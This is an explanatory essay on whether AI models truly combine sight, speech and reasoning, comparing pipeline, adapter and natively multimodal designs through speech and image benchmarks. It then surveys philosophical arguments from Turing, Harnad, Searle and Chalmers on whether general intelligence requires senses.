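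Chunking could then turn the accepted answer into a rule, so the robot would not have to ask again. If a call to the model takes two seconds, 40 decision cycles pass before the answer arrives, whereas a learned rule acts within one. The rule would also give people a readable record, which a neural network does not.

Two difficulties make it hard for Soar to learn rules from a language model's answers. Soar does not chunk decisions that involve chance, because the new rule would fix one outcome of a process that might have gone differently, and language models usually give different answers to the same question. A wrong answer would be worse, because the robot would learn it as a rule and keep acting on it. Laird and his colleagues plan to let Soar keep rules learned from chance decisions only after enough experience to show that they are probably right. This would help with both problems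 if the agent could tell when a rule had failed.

The most important experiment for these hybrids would be to run the same language model on the same tasks, once with an ordinary harness and once inside the architecture, and compare success, cost and the number of human corrections. Researchers would have to use current models and repeat the experiment as models improve, because an architecture that makes up for a weak model's poor planning may add little to a model that plans well by itself.

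## Do current AI models combine sight, speech and reasoning or only connect them?

Many AI products can now look at a photograph, listen to a question about it and answer aloud. Developers build these systems in three main ways, which differ in how early the parts begin to share information. To test how well the parts are combined, researchers have given models the same problem as text, as an image and as speech. A model that fully combined its abilities would do about equally well on all three. Most models do best with text, though the strongest have narrowed the gap.

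### One question, three designs

Suppose a kitchen tap won't stop running. Its owner photographs the three valves under the sink and asks a phone, in a doubtful voice, "I turn the left one?" The pipes cross behind the valves, so the left valve feeds the dishwasher and the middle one feeds the tap.

In a pipeline, a speech recogniser turns the recording into "I turn the left one". This transcript leaves out the sound of running water and, if it has no question mark, the rising pitch that made this a question. Another program describes the photograph, perhaps as "three valves under a sink with metal pipes", which leaves out the fact that the pipes cross. A language model reads both texts and writes a reply, but they don't contain enough information to pick the right valve. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models for transcription, language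 and speech, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). OpenAI admits that the chain could lose information and that its responses were slow and stilted.

An adapter model connects the parts earlier. Its core is a language model that the developer has already trained on text, and which represents each *token*, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) lists the other components of the kind that handles pictures. An encoder, also trained beforehand, turns the image into tokens for small patches of it, and an adapter converts these into the kind of numbers that the language model uses for words. The simplest adapter does one multiplication and one addition:

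h = Wv + b

Here v is the encoder's list of numbers for a patch, h is the list that the language model receives, and W and b are learned during training. If v has 1,024 numbers and h has 4,096, W contains about 4.2 million parameters. A fairly small language model has several billion, so an adapter can add vision with relatively few extra parameters.

The model now receives the photograph of the valves as hundreds of patch tokens, so it may be able to follow a pipe from one patch to the next. An audio encoder can deliver the recording in the same way. But the adapter cannot restore information that an encoder dropped. Training an encoder to transcribe speech would do little to make it keep tone of voice or the sound of water. Training one to match pictures with captions would teach it little about which pipe runs behind which, because captions seldom mention it. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade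 Equivalence Hypothesis*, studied Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, two speech models of roughly this kind, built on the language models Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 respectively.

A natively multimodal model learns from text, images and sound together from the start. Developers turn all of them into tokens, put these in one sequence and train a single network to predict each token from the ones before it. Training maximises the sum, over every position k, of

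log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

where xₖ may be a word, a patch of a picture or a slice of sound. Any link that improves the predictions is worth learning, such as the link between a hiss and a picture of an open tap. A model like this could use the photograph while it is still working out the owner's words. It can still lose detail, because turning a picture or a recording into tokens compresses it, and it will use sound poorly if the training data contained little sound.

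Google has described its Gemini models as natively multimodal since the first version in 2023. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which replaced the three-model chain, processed and generated audio within a single model. Developers disclose much less about how they train their leading models, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the training data a black box in *XModBench*. But they note that, according to official reports, Gemini 2.5 and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni were trained on huge datasets that alternate between modalities.

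### Talking and thinking in separate models

Voice products have not moved steadily toward a single network. GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, again divides the work between two models. The conversational model listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. When a question needs a web search or long reasoning, it passes the task to the second model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. Since September, developers have been able to pair the conversational model with a text model of their choice, such as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026).

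Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe this as decoupling "talking" from deeper "thinking". When a conversation begins, the server also opens a session with the reasoning model and loads the context, so the model is ready before the first difficult question. Other parts of the product need the conversation divided into separate messages, as in a written chat, so the server uses partial transcripts and timing to determine who is speaking and treats the newest message as provisional until the speaker is clear.

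This arrangement resembles a pipeline when the voice model hands over a task. If the reasoning model reads only text, the tap owner's doubtful tone reaches it only if the voice model puts the doubt into words. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* page lists images and video as unsupported, so the voice model cannot see the valves. ChatGPT users can upload a picture, but another model has to process it. Unlike in the old pipeline, the voice model keeps talking while the reasoning model works, and it can send further requests.

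### How errors compound

When stages fail independently, their success rates multiply, as they did for the five-step task with 90% components. If a pipeline's speech recogniser is right 95% of the time, its language model 90% and its speech synthesiser 95%, the whole pipeline is right

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

or about 81% of the time. A single model that was right 85% of the time would beat this pipeline despite being worse than each of its parts. Even a perfect language model would raise the pipeline only to about 90%.

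Real pipelines often do better than the multiplication suggests, because a language model can work out what a garbled sentence meant. If it correctly interpreted half of the bad transcripts, the first number would rise to 0.975 and the product to about 83%. Billa connected a large and a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper to the same language model. The small version made noticeably more mistakes, yet both pipelines sorted news stories by topic with 85.0% accuracy. On common-sense questions they scored 79.3% and 78.7%.

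Some transcription mistakes do change the answer. One question concerned a mountie at a subway, and the recogniser wrote "Amante" for "mountie". Without that clue to Canada, the pipeline chose New York instead of Toronto. Ultravox, which takes in the audio directly, made the same mistake and gave the same wrong answer, so putting everything in one model does not remove this kind of error.

Neither design always performs better. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Omni listening directly with a pipeline. On reasoning puzzles, the pipeline scored 7.5 points higher than direct listening, but 5.3 points lower than the model did with a perfect transcript. On spoken general-knowledge questions, the pipeline did worse than direct listening.

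### When a transcript is enough

Billa proposed a way to predict when listening directly should help. Call the recording A, its transcript T and the correct answer Y. The extra information in the sound is

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

which, by the data processing inequality, cannot be negative. For a trivia question it is close to zero. For a sarcastic remark it may be large, since "great job" can be praise or the opposite. Where it is close to zero, a speech model and a pipeline built on the same language model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

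Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matching pipeline. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its pipeline.

Billa then examined the two models' internal numbers. Numbers from near the end of Ultravox's processing, converted into words, gave fragments such as "the House of Commons in July", where the speaker had mentioned the House of Commons and a date in April 1992. When Billa erased the part of the numbers that predicted the text, both models' accuracy fell almost to zero on every task. Erasing an equally large random part lowered Ultravox's accuracy by 4 points on news topics and 12 on common-sense questions, so the procedure itself does some damage, but far less. Both models seem to depend on something like an internal transcript of the speech.

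Ultravox used more than the words Billa recovered. It judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with 84% accuracy, while a copy of its language model that received only those words scored 51%, about chance.

Most of the open speech models Billa tested did no better than the pipelines at recognising emotion or sarcasm, where hearing tone of voice should give them an advantage. Ultravox's final layers still contained information about pitch and loudness, but erasing it lowered the model's emotion score by only about 3 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash did use something in the sound, spotting sarcasm 68% of the time against 60% for the best pipeline. But noise affected it more than that pipeline. When other voices babbled as loudly as the speaker, it went from 2 points ahead on the film reviews to nearly 6 points behind.

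These models are old, but other work also finds that the benefit of direct listening depends on the task. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) reports that a model given text instead of speech scored about 70 on tasks that depend on the words and 44 on tasks that depend more on how someone speaks. On 2,420 questions of the second kind, *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* found that two speech models scored 34 and 27 points higher with the recording than with text alone, though part of the gain came from how the models formatted their answers.

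### The same problem, spoken

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, built a test, VERA, to measure how much reasoning ability voice systems lose. They began with about 22,000 items from written tests and discarded any that needed a diagram or required a listener to remember too much. They reworded the rest for speech, for example writing "2024" as "twenty twenty-four", and generated recordings. The final 2,931 items cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science, facts, web research and long documents. They tested 12 voice systems, including their own pipeline, LiveAnswer, in which GPT-5 does the reasoning and a faster model narrates it.

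| System | Maths | Science | Facts | Average of all five groups | Seconds to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, written (low effort) | 74.8% | 42.2% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o, written | 10.4% | 21.7% | 37.5% | 16.5% | 1.0 |
| GPT-realtime, spoken | 6.1% | 13.0% | 27.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 |
| LiveAnswer pipeline, spoken | 59.1% | 31.7% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 10.5 |

Most of the 69-point gap in mathematics between GPT-5 and OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime seems to come from the voice model's lack of long reasoning, and much less of it from sound. GPT-4o, which received the questions in writing but did not reason at length before answering, solved only 10.4% of the mathematics problems. However, GPT-5 and GPT-realtime are different models, and Lin and colleagues say that their study is not a controlled experiment.

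Lin and colleagues think live speech makes long reasoning harder. A model writing a solution can change course before it answers, but a voice model has to start talking almost at once and cannot take back what it has said. Extra time did not help one open model that had not learned to use it well. Its "thinking" mode raised its delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, and its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%.

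LiveAnswer shows that handoffs between components can lower performance. GPT-5 scored about 16 points lower in mathematics when it was placed between a recogniser and a narrator. On questions about long documents, the pipeline scored 0.2%, compared with 80.8% for GPT-5 in writing. Those questions required exact wording, which the narrator changed.

Voice models have improved a lot since then, at least on easier problems. In 2024 the testing company Artificial Analysis turned written reasoning puzzles into recordings to create Big Bench Audio, a test described in *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024). GPT-4o's audio version scores 54.3%, and GPT Realtime from August 2025 scores 83.3%. By December 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, GPT-Realtime-2 had reached 96.6%, Gemini 4 Live 98.3% and the best model 99.8%. A model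 that scores 98.3% could gain at most 1.7 points from getting the questions in writing, so the gap between speech and text has practically closed on puzzles of this difficulty. Scores on Big Bench Audio are a poor guide to harder reasoning, however. Around the time GPT Realtime answered five in six of the test's questions correctly, it solved only about one in sixteen of VERA's mathematics problems.

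When GPT-6 Astra reasons for it, GPT-Live-1 scores 90.1% on Big Bench Audio, a lower score than GPT-Realtime-2's. On spoken customer-service tasks that require looking things up and taking actions, GPT-Live-1 succeeds 74.5% of the time, compared with 39.8% for GPT-Realtime-2. GPT-Live-1 ran with extra instructions and a different simulated caller, so the comparison is not quite even. Still, a separate reasoning model appears to help more with long tasks than with short puzzles.

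In smaller open models, much of the remaining gap between speech and text can come from one weakness. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces most of the gap in two models to puzzles about a chain of people who accuse one another of lying. Both models did no better than chance when they heard these puzzles, though one solved 91.6% of them in writing. Without these puzzles, one model was slightly better at speech than at text, and the other's gap shrank from 13.1 points to 3.9. Prompting the models to list the people first raised their scores on the spoken puzzles by 16 and 24 points. Training helps too. After extra training in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni scored 76.8% on spoken questions and 78.6% on written ones.

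### The same problem, as a picture

*Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) tested models on 500 mathematics problems in three forms: typed text, plain images of black text on a white background, and the model's own copy of the text in each image. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 75.5% of the problems from typed text, 70.9% from images and 76.4% from its own copies. It could read the problems and solve them, but it did worse when it had to do both at once.

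Lau and colleagues also stress that 92% of the model's wrong answers came on problems it had read correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model read 97% of all problems correctly. Misreading did matter when it happened, since the model answered 11 of the 16 misread problems wrongly, compared with 27% of those it had read correctly. The recovery from the model's own copies is better evidence that reading was not the main problem.

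In another test, *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions on many subjects and replaced about four or five phrases in each, such as "cards" or "gas tank", with images. All 42 models they tested did worse on the altered questions, by between 4.2 and 47.4 points and by 19.6 on average. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

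| Model | Test | In writing | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Graduate science, printed as an image | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Graduate science, printed as an image | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Graduate science, printed as an image | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Words replaced by pictures | 98.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Words replaced by pictures | 97.2% | 88.7% |
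| GPT-4o | Words replaced by pictures | 91.3% | 69.3% |

Hua and colleagues checked whether the extra image data confused the models. When they restored the written words and added blank white pictures, accuracy stayed within one point. When they replaced the words with pictures of the same words in print, seven of nine models lost between 0.4 and 7 points, much less than with natural pictures. For the stronger models, then, most of the drop with natural pictures came from difficulty working out what a picture stood for. The pictures themselves may explain some of that difficulty. Two people asked to choose the intended phrase for each picture were right 92% and 89% of the time, so losing a few points is not clear evidence of poor vision.

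Researchers disagree about why models reason worse when text is shown to them as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) finds that they write much shorter answers to problems given as images, skipping the step-by-step working. Lau and colleagues tested answer length among other possible causes and concluded that it did not explain the gap they found. The remedies are similar, though. *Reading, Not Thinking* trains models on image problems using the models' own written reasoning, while Lau and colleagues train a model on the image versions of problems it solves only as text. The models Lau and colleagues trained also improved on diagrams, charts and questions about the space around a robot, although the training images contained only printed text. Evidently the models could already see more in a picture than they used in their reasoning.

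XModBench comes closest to testing sight, sound and language together. It poses each question in six forms, with the four possible answers in a different modality from the question. A barking dog may appear as a photograph, a recording or the words "dog barking". People scored between 86% and 96% in every form. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 88.6% when it matched pictures or video to written answers, 71.0% when it matched sounds to written answers, and only 58.9% when it matched sounds to pictures. In one case it identified a recorded didgeridoo when the answers were written but not when they were photographs.

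Wang and colleagues also gave Gemini models the picture and the sound together. Compared with the picture alone, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.2 points and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 5.4, so neither model gained much from having both. The result is a year old and predates Gemini 4.

### Do the modalities share an inner representation?

The didgeridoo mistake is what one would expect from a model that connects sounds to words and pictures to words but connects sounds to pictures only weakly. *Process then Retrieve* describes related problems in adapter models. The internal numbers that represent images tend to lie in a different region from those that represent text, so a picture of a valve may lie closer to a picture of a dog than to the word "valve". Timing is also a problem. To answer "Who designed this tower?", a model has to recognise the tower and then recall the architect.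 If recognition takes up most of the network's layers, the tower's identity arrives after the early layers that retrieve facts have finished.

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* finds that speech and text come to have similar representations inside a model while the steps that produce the answer still differ, so similar representations alone are not enough to show that a model combines the two.

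Many speech models seem to bring the modalities together through text. Billa's inner transcripts are one sign of this, and *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) provides another. It compares models that produce only sound with models that also write text internally as they speak. The sound-only models were much weaker at language, although they had learned local patterns of speech almost as well. Using text this way does combine the modalities, because it lets speech draw on everything the model learned from reading. It works badly for things that people rarely put into words, such as how the pipes cross under the sink.

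Cristian Sminchisescu, a computer vision researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* (2026) that a common representation would not be enough, because a system must also work out which signals come from the same thing. Suppose the tap owner's recording contains a hiss. A model may place "hiss" and "leaking valve" close together and still fail to identify which of the three valves is leaking, or whether the hiss comes from the tap. To do so, it would have to track each valve over time and compare the sound with the video as the owner moves the camera. Sminchisescu adds that sharing one network between tasks does not give a model this kind of consistent picture of a scene.

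### Is joining modalities the wrong route?

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, argues that the multimodal approach is "sure to fail in the near term" as a way to build a machine with the full range of human abilities. He counts physical abilities, such as repairing a car or untying a knot, as part of that range.

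Spiegel mainly objects that developers train a module for each modality and then force the modules' outputs into one space. Early methods pushed a picture and its caption toward the same point, although one picture has many correct captions and people can carry out one instruction with many different movements. Newer methods are less strict, but Spiegel argues that a point in the shared space still holds only part of a concept. The programs that turn the point back into words or images each fill in the rest differently, so the model's concepts may be inconsistent with one another.

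Spiegel also doubts that text and images are sensible categories. People read with their eyes, so a system that understood the visual world as people do would not need a separate channel for reading text. He would use one perception system for images, text and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. Specialised processing could then develop by itself.

The experiments with printed text and swapped pictures support part of this case by showing that a model's abilities depend on how it receives a problem. They also show that developers can reduce this dependence without starting again. When Hua and colleagues trained a small model on questions with words replaced by pictures, its gap fell from 26.8 points to 16.7, with no loss on written questions. Training only on the written versions had widened the gap. Natively multimodal training removes the separately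 trained modules that Spiegel objects to, though engineers still decide in advance what counts as a modality. He also objects that models copy human concepts and do not learn to form their own, but this would apply equally to a model that handled only text.

*AGI is Here*, a post that does not respond to Spiegel directly, takes a rival view. It accepts that today's models lack complete perception and robot bodies but counts them as a minimal form of AGI. Claude and ChatGPT cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, which the post attributes mostly to the harness. It predicts that current models could do it given a few weeks and some advances in robotics, perhaps using millions of tokens. But a harness that sends a language model written reports from a robot's cameras and fingers would be a pipeline, with the same losses and delays as one for speech. Spreading peanut butter without tearing the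 bread takes constant small adjustments, so a report that arrives two seconds late is of little use.

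## Can a system without sight or hearing be generally intelligent?

The modality claim, that a system must be able to see and hear to be generally intelligent, would rule out any machine that works only in text. Alan Turing did not require either ability. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator questions two hidden players and tries to tell which one is a machine.

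In Turing's imitation game, the players type their answers so that their voices cannot give them away. Turing liked this because it drew "a fairly sharp line" between people's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin to make it more human. Players could boast about their strength or charm, but the interrogator could not ask for a demonstration.

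Turing also guessed that the brain stores at least ten billion binary digits (bits), most of them for visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than one billion to play the game well, "at any rate against a blind man". His figure was far too low for today's methods. A fairly small modern language model, with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits. But he evidently accepted a blind man as a player in a test of thinking. He also seems to have realised that a sighted opponent might be harder to match, since the interrogator could ask what things look like.

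Later in the paper Turing suggests building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but this did not worry him. He pointed to Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind from infancy, as evidence that education can succeed if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

Yet Turing also took the senses seriously as a way to teach a machine. He ended by suggesting that researchers could start with a very abstract activity such as chess, or could give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as people teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and wanted researchers to try both.

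### Words and the things they name

Forty years later, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that typed conversation was too narrow a test. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), he proposed a *Total Turing Test*, in which the candidate has to be a robot because it must do everything people can do in the real world of objects and other people, so well that nobody can tell the difference.

He argued that a theory covering only a fragment of human ability can fit by accident, just as any number of false laws of motion could work for a few objects in a few situations. Fewer wrong theories will fit the whole range of abilities. He also doubted that language could exist on its own. Many species can move around and handle objects without language, but he knew of none that had language without those skills. He found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects "till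 doomsday" without ever having encountered any.

Harnad called the underlying difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) takes from his 1990 paper the example of a machine that has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The machine can look up one string of characters and find others, then look those up in turn, but it never connects the characters to the things they refer to, such as a horse or a river.

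*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that Harnad's solution starts with perception. The system first forms copies of what its senses register, which let it tell one thing from another. It then reduces these copies to the features that distinguish a category, such as the shape that horses share. The category's name is now a grounded symbol, because the system can pick out the things the name refers to. The system can then learn new categories from words alone. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the phrase "a horse with stripes".

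Only some words need this direct contact. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Harnad and his co-authors treat a dictionary as a network that links each word to the words in its definition, and look for a small set of words from which a reader could learn the rest. If a dictionary defines "good" as "not bad" and "bad" as "not good", a reader who knows "not" has to learn only one of the pair from elsewhere. They allow that people may get this starting set from their senses or be born with it. The argument therefore requires some contact with the world, but not necessarily sight or hearing. Harnad used vision as his main example in 1991 but wrote that any other sense would have served.

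He also thought that an argument by the philosopher John Searle would not apply to a robot. Searle imagined sitting in a room and following written rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. People outside would believe that someone in the room understood Chinese, but Searle would understand none of it. He concluded that a computer following the same rules would not understand Chinese either. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts his view that adding cameras and microphones would not help, because they would supply "just more Chinese".

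Harnad replied that Searle can make this argument only if he does everything the machine does. If he receives just the symbols that come out of the camera, he has left out part of the machine's work, so his failure to see doesn't show that the machine can't see. If he looks at the objects himself, he does see them. Multimodal models raise this disagreement in practice, because the tokens that represent a photograph can be regarded either as part of the model's sight or as more symbols that mean nothing to it.

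Harnad's prediction about conversation did not hold up. Language models trained only on text now chat coherently about horses and rivers. Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Visual General Intelligence*, point out that GPT-3, an early large language model, developed broad abilities without images, sound or a body. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, admits that he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do. He suggests that language at a very large scale contains regularities that help, but he still denies that ChatGPT understands, because nothing connects its words directly to the things they name. His objection is now about meaning and no longer predicts what a machine without senses will fail to do.

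Another critic thought Harnad's robot was unnecessary because Turing's typed test was already too hard. According to *Peeking behind the screen*, only something with a human body and a human life could pass the typed test if the questioning were rigorous enough. An interrogator could ask, for instance, whether a wet sleeve is more annoying than a stone in the shoe, and compare the answer with what most people say. The paper compares the test to one that certifies people as strong only if they can manage a rock weighing 25 tonnes. Anyone who passed would be strong, but nobody will pass, so the test is useless. On this view, a body helps a machine pass for human, but passing for human is different from being intelligent.

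### Three ways to need a sense

Harnad expected critics to object that blind people have minds too. He answered that it is better to explain the normal case before its exceptions, and that a mind can survive the loss of vision but probably not the loss of every sense. This is reasonable advice about research, but by accepting minds without sight, Harnad gives up the strict modality claim.

The example of blindness also shows that "need" has several meanings. A woman who goes blind at forty is as intelligent as before, so she does not need sight to *have* intelligence. But she learned about the world partly by looking at it, so her case leaves open whether a mind needs sight to *acquire* intelligence. She can no longer read a printed map, so she needs sight, or a substitute for it, to *show* her intelligence in some tasks. People often treat evidence about one of these needs as if it settled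 the others.

### Thinking without any senses

The philosopher David Chalmers took up the first of these questions in a lecture in January 2023. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) asks whether there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never had any senses, including bodily ones, or even mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described an earlier, related case, the floating man, who comes into existence fully formed in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought that the man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has senses but cannot use them.

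Chalmers starts by claiming that we can coherently imagine a system with no senses that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He holds that what we can coherently imagine is possible unless something defeats the inference. One defeater might be a discovery that all thinking consists of some process that requires senses, in the way that chemists discovered that water is H₂O.

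Chalmers finds no good reason to believe that all thought requires the senses. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that concepts consist of sensory representations, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Others hold that thought depends on the thinker's surroundings or body, and the case for this is good for some thoughts but weak as a claim about all of them. Even if human thinking turned out to require the senses in some hidden way, machines could do something that met every other condition for thought. Chalmers calls this "schminking" and says that it would matter just as much as thinking.

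A pure thinker, meaning one with no senses, could think about numbers, logic, causes and its own existence, and could speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp concepts such as "red", "loud" or "painful", and it would understand space only mathematically. It also could not think of Barack Obama as a particular man, because nothing would connect it to him.

Language would remove many of these limits. Chalmers next imagines a pure thinker that can also exchange messages. When someone tells it that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, it can begin to think about Obama, as a newspaper reader who has never met him does, because other speakers connect it to him. It still would not know what red looks like, but it could use the word sensibly by relying on people who do know.

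Chalmers's argument is weakest where it moves from what we can imagine to what is possible. Many people think they can imagine a perpetual-motion machine, though none is possible, and Chalmers calls his own arguments far from conclusive. Even if a system could think without senses, we would not thereby know how to build one. Chalmers also believes that a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. His argument is therefore about having thoughts, and he partly agrees with Harnad about how they are acquired.

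### Hawking, an alien and a brain in a vat

In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reject the demand that an intelligent system have a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They conclude that critics demand bodies only of AI, and that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

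Readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, replied sharply to the commentary, and their replies are informal but identify real difficulties. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking was an embodied human being who pursued his own goals with technical help, and so was very unlike a brain in a vat. Conner also objected that the commentary conflates intelligence with general intelligence, since we might call the alien intelligent without knowing whether its intelligence was general. He thought the better reason for requiring a body is that a general intelligence must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it.

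Daniel Story used the commentary's own definition to argue that the alien would be intelligent but not generally intelligent. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, and controlling one's movements is arguably one of these. But by the same reasoning, a person with total paralysis would lack general intelligence. To avoid this conclusion, Story would have to say that such a person keeps a general intelligence that the body cannot express, and then the same could be true of the alien.

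Hawking is weak evidence for the modality claim. His illness took away his movement and later his voice, but it began after an ordinary childhood, and he could see and hear throughout his life. The alien and the brain in the vat are not much better evidence. A radio is an input channel, and the alien may have learned physics with senses unknown to us. In the usual philosophical story, a computer feeds the brain the signals that eyes and ears would have sent. All three examples show that a mind can reveal itself through a very narrow channel, but none of these minds developed with only that channel.

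Tim Maudlin raised an older objection, that a large enough table of stored answers could respond correctly to anything typed on a keyboard without being at all intelligent. It is a good objection to judging minds by output alone, but it does not support the claim that general intelligence requires sight or hearing, because a still larger table could store a response to every possible camera image.

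### Learning about a world one cannot see

Helen Keller's case is better, though imperfect, evidence of how a mind acquires intelligence. An illness left her deaf and blind at nineteen months, after she had seen and heard a good deal. As Chalmers notes, she kept her other senses, including touch, taste, smell and the sense of her own body. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled words into her palm, and the breakthrough came when she spelled "water" while water from a pump ran over Keller's other hand. Turing was right that a pupil can do without eyes and ears. But the scene at the pump is also a clear example of Harnad's grounding, since Keller connected a word to a thing by feeling both.

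People who have never seen give stronger evidence about sight. They learn to speak, run businesses, do mathematics and use colour words sensibly. They commonly know that blood is red and that pink is closer to red than to green, which they can only have learned from what others say and write. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on optics. People who have never seen do not know how red looks, and Chalmers says the same of his pure thinkers.

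Evidence from deaf children supports Turing's condition about communication. Those who grow up with sign language acquire language normally, but those without a language they can perceive in their early years may never fully catch up. Children therefore need some two-way channel of communication, but it need not involve hearing. Sminchisescu reports that people who lose a sense often compensate with others and that the brain reorganises itself, although much depends on which sense they lose and when.

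None of this applies directly to a machine that has only ever received text. A blind mathematician has hands, a sense of balance and years of experience moving among physical objects. The machine has none of these, so it is a test of whether a mind could learn about the world from words alone.

Chalmers summarises studies by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and others that suggest a language model can learn a lot from text alone. They compared the internal representations of text-only models with those of multimodal models and found that both arranged colours and spatial directions in nearly the same pattern. In such a pattern, for example, orange lies between red and yellow, although the text-only model has never received an image of any of these colours.

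A system can know how things relate to one another without being able to identify any of them. For example, a system that knows only which points of the compass are opposite and which are neighbours cannot point in any direction. If someone shows it north, it can work out south, but it cannot tell east from west. If someone also shows it east, it can identify all four. This fits the dictionary research, in which a small set of grounded words supports the rest. It would also explain a finding that Chalmers mentions, that researchers can adapt a text model's representations to control a body with only brief extra training.

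In early tests on standardised exams, such as those for law school, OpenAI found that GPT-4 usually did about equally well with and without image input. Chalmers expects models with and without vision to perform similarly whenever they get the same information, since a powerful text-only model could learn from a picture written out as text.

That condition is hard to meet. An ordinary photograph of 12 million pixels, with three colour values for each, takes 36 million numbers to write out, and nobody does this for the world's photographs. People's written descriptions leave much out. Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu, who contributed to the paper by Kataoka and colleagues, give as examples how a particular stroller folds and how dough responds to a rolling pin. A text-only model can miss such things however much it reads, because hardly anyone has described them.

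The example of the written-out photograph also weakens the distinction between sensing and processing text, on which the modality claim relies. Text models and multimodal models both ultimately process strings of numbers. If numbers from a camera give a machine sight, it is not obvious why the same numbers typed as text would not. Chalmers does not settle the question but leans towards counting the processing of typed numbers as a sort of sensing too.

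### Perception as a foundation

Two papers from 2026 argue that sight and hearing matter to intelligence in a way that lists of abilities don't capture. Sminchisescu objects that frameworks for AGI usually treat perception as one more domain to test, like mathematics or games. He regards it as the process by which a mind acquires, maintains and corrects its knowledge of the world. He argues that even abstract mathematics grew out of human perception and action, and that mathematicians still rely on diagrams and spatial intuition.

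The second is a white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop and collects ten positions on whether a general intelligence could emerge from visual experience. It opens with the argument that vision may be a foundation of intelligence and not just an input to it, because advanced eyes appeared roughly half a billion years ago, whereas language is extremely recent. Yuki Asano, one of the contributors, argues that depth, motion and the persistence of objects exist before anyone names them, and that a system should learn these before language. Zhuang Liu describes language as "a compressed form of human experience", so a machine that reads gets that experience second-hand.

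Another contributor, Yilun Du, cites a classic experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in pairs that received closely matched visual input, but only one kitten in each pair controlled that input by its own movements. Only those kittens developed normal visually guided behaviour. The result is good evidence that an animal needs to act to learn to use its eyes, but the experiment did not test whether an animal needs eyes to become intelligent.

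The evolutionary argument has a similar limit. Animals evolved eyes before language, but a builder of machines need not follow that order. Language models became fluent before they had any senses. It is true, and important, that they borrowed their knowledge from people who could see. But this shows only that somebody had to perceive the world, not that the machine itself had to.

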